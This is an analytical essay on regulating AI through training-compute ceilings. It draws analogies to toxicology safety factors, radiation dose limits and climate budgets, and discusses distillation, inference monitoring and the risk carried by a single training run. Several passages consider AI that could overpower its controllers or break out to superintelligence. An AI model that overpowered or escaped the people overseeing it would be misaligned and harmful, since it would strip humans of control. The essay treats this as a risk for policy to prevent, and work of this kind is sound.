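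Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, opens another gap in a compute ceiling. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says the technique "decouples" the abilities of the model in use from the original training run. A distilled model can generally learn only what a larger one can already do, so a ceiling in force from the beginning would have left little to copy. But by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

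Regulators can close some of these gaps by counting more of the compute. Scher and colleagues would prohibit post-training an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP, and Aguirre would add a large model's compute to the total of any smaller model trained with its help. Inference is harder to count because one user may run a model for a second and another for a month. Barnett's 2026 paper suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that fifteen have a basis in today's commercial technology, but none is adequate against a well-equipped state.

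The best argument for setting the ceiling on compute is that compute still drives progress at the frontier. *Secret Sauce* found that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods that developers shared improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. A ceiling would therefore hold back the most capable models, even if it missed some dangerous ones below it. The ceiling could include an allowance for post-training and inference, as carbon budgets do for methane, but nobody has measured how large that allowance should be.

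### Correcting a limit after harm

Researchers could count cancers among survivors of the atomic bombs, but the catastrophe that MIRI's team most fears would leave no survivors to study. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw a similar contrast with aviation, where engineers can calculate risk from past failures. Scher and colleagues compare their agreement with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has remained in force although four more countries acquired nuclear weapons. But they write that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen "even once".

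A record of harmless runs is limited evidence that the next run will be safe. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 per run would take 30,000 runs without a catastrophe, and all of them would have to be comparable to the next one.

Regulators could look for warnings in smaller models, tests of dangerous abilities and minor incidents. But a developer could dispute whether a worrying test result means danger, much as other agencies disputed whether the change in immune cells behind EFSA's limit for bisphenol A meant harm.

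A more basic problem with studying smaller models is that regulators have to extrapolate up from them, into a range that nobody has observed, whereas toxicologists extrapolate down from large doses. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. Tests on small models would make the method look like a modest improvement.

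Incidents are most useful when the same kind of harm occurs at many scales. Investigators can learn something about major cyberattacks from minor ones, for example. They can learn much less from incidents about a danger that begins only when a model can overpower the people controlling it, because no weaker model could have caused it. Incidents and other warnings can give a regulator good reason to lower a compute ceiling, but their absence can't show that the ceiling is low enough.

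### What a factor of ten would stand for

The tenfold safety factors used for chemicals represent biological differences that toxicologists can measure. No comparable evidence suggests that a dangerous model needs ten times the compute of a harmless one.

It is possible to build a factor from things that researchers have measured about AI. A toxicologist's factor is meant to ensure that even a sensitive person is no worse off than the animals that stayed healthy. The equivalent for AI would ensure that no permitted model is more capable than one that has already proved harmless:

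ceiling = largest harmless run / (a year's progress × later post-training × difference between developers)

Suppose the projected largest run of 2026, about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, turns out to be harmless, and methods improve threefold before the next review. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single post-training innovation is usually worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute. The difference between developers could be anything from 1, if the largest run was already the most efficient, to 61. The two extremes are

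1.4 × 10^27 / (3 × 5 × 1) ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

1.4 × 10^27 / (3 × 30 × 61) ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The traditional factor of 100 lies between the two calculated factors, 15 and 5,490, but that range is too wide to single it out. The calculation does give a reason for each part of the margin, and better measurements could narrow the range. It still depends on someone establishing that the largest run was harmless, and no test can show that a model has no dangerous abilities, whereas a pathologist can examine a rat at the end of a study. The margin for progress also has to keep growing until someone revises the ceiling, while the gap between rats and people stays the same.

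### One run instead of many exposures

In the earlier example of a million people who each receive 1 mSv, the linear no-threshold model predicted about 50 deaths. If that is right, chance will rarely move the total outside about 36 to 64. A regulator can compare the predicted deaths with the cost of preventing the exposure.

Suppose that one training run has a one-in-20,000 chance, the same as the added risk to each of those people, of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The average toll is 400,000 deaths, but the run would almost certainly kill nobody and would otherwise kill everyone. Because the average matches neither outcome, it is a poor basis for a price like the NRC's $5,200 per person-rem.

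Adding up the risk of many runs is difficult too, because the total depends on whether the risks are independent. If 1,000 developers each make such a run and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%. If all the runs share the same methods, and so are either all safe or all dangerous, the chance stays at one in 20,000. With radiation, the expected number of cancers is the same whether or not the individual risks are independent.

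The limits that aviation and nuclear regulators set on single disasters are a better guide for compute ceilings than limits on radiation doses, though AI lacks the record of failures that informed those disaster limits. Many other AI harms, such as fraud, are small and frequent enough to measure with ordinary averages. Rules on how people use models would target those harms more precisely than a ceiling on training.

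The training run is still a sensible place for a strict limit because it is easier to control than the use of the trained model. Barnett (2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Failing to stop one training run could therefore create thousands of places where harm might begin.

### Which failures regulators can repair

The easiest problem to deal with is the missing rationale for a safety factor, because governments can state the odds of harm they are accepting instead of applying a safety factor of 100. The next easiest is that FLOP is only weakly linked to danger. A broader count can include post-training and distillation, though including inference would require continuous monitoring.

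Officials can manage the growing capability that each FLOP yields for a few years, as long as they keep lowering the ceiling and it stays high enough for inspectors to enforce. After that, governments would have to slow the research itself, and they can't withdraw a method once it is public. Barnett's 2026 paper lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. It rates continued algorithmic progress and new approaches such as inference scaling as "almost impossible" to reverse, but a government's refusal to accept inspections as reversible.

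The all-or-nothing nature of a single run is harder still to address. Regulators can demand better odds and allow fewer runs, but no rule can make the harm from one catastrophe average out predictably. The lack of observable harm to learn from is the worst problem because it also undermines the other repairs. Without observable harm, officials can't check the experts' odds or find out whether they have lowered the ceiling far enough. Barnett argues that there may be no visible sign before a "point of no return" and advises governments to act early. That is reasonable advice about when to start, but it supports a ceiling of 10^22 as well as one of 10^25.

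### Where climate comes closer, and where it doesn't

Of the three precedents, climate policy is the closest to compute on the two hardest problems. Scientists have only one planet to study, and governments had to choose a temperature limit before most of the damage had happened, even though some of it will be permanent.

Even so, climate scientists have much more to work with, including the physics of carbon dioxide and geological records of warmer periods. No single power station decides the outcome, and most damage increases with each tenth of a degree of warming, so governments can watch the damage grow and respond.

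A tonne of carbon dioxide also causes about the same warming whenever people emit it. At the start of 2026, the remaining budget for 1.5°C was 130 billion tonnes, or three years of present emissions. If the warming from each tonne tripled every year, as the productivity of a FLOP may, that budget would last less than two years.

Exceeding a compute ceiling may also be harder to reverse than exceeding a climate limit. A world that overshoots 1.5°C could in principle remove carbon dioxide and cool down again, even if some losses remained. A leading open model's files take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett points out that a government that trained a dangerous model and then deleted every copy might have no way to prove the deletion to anyone else.
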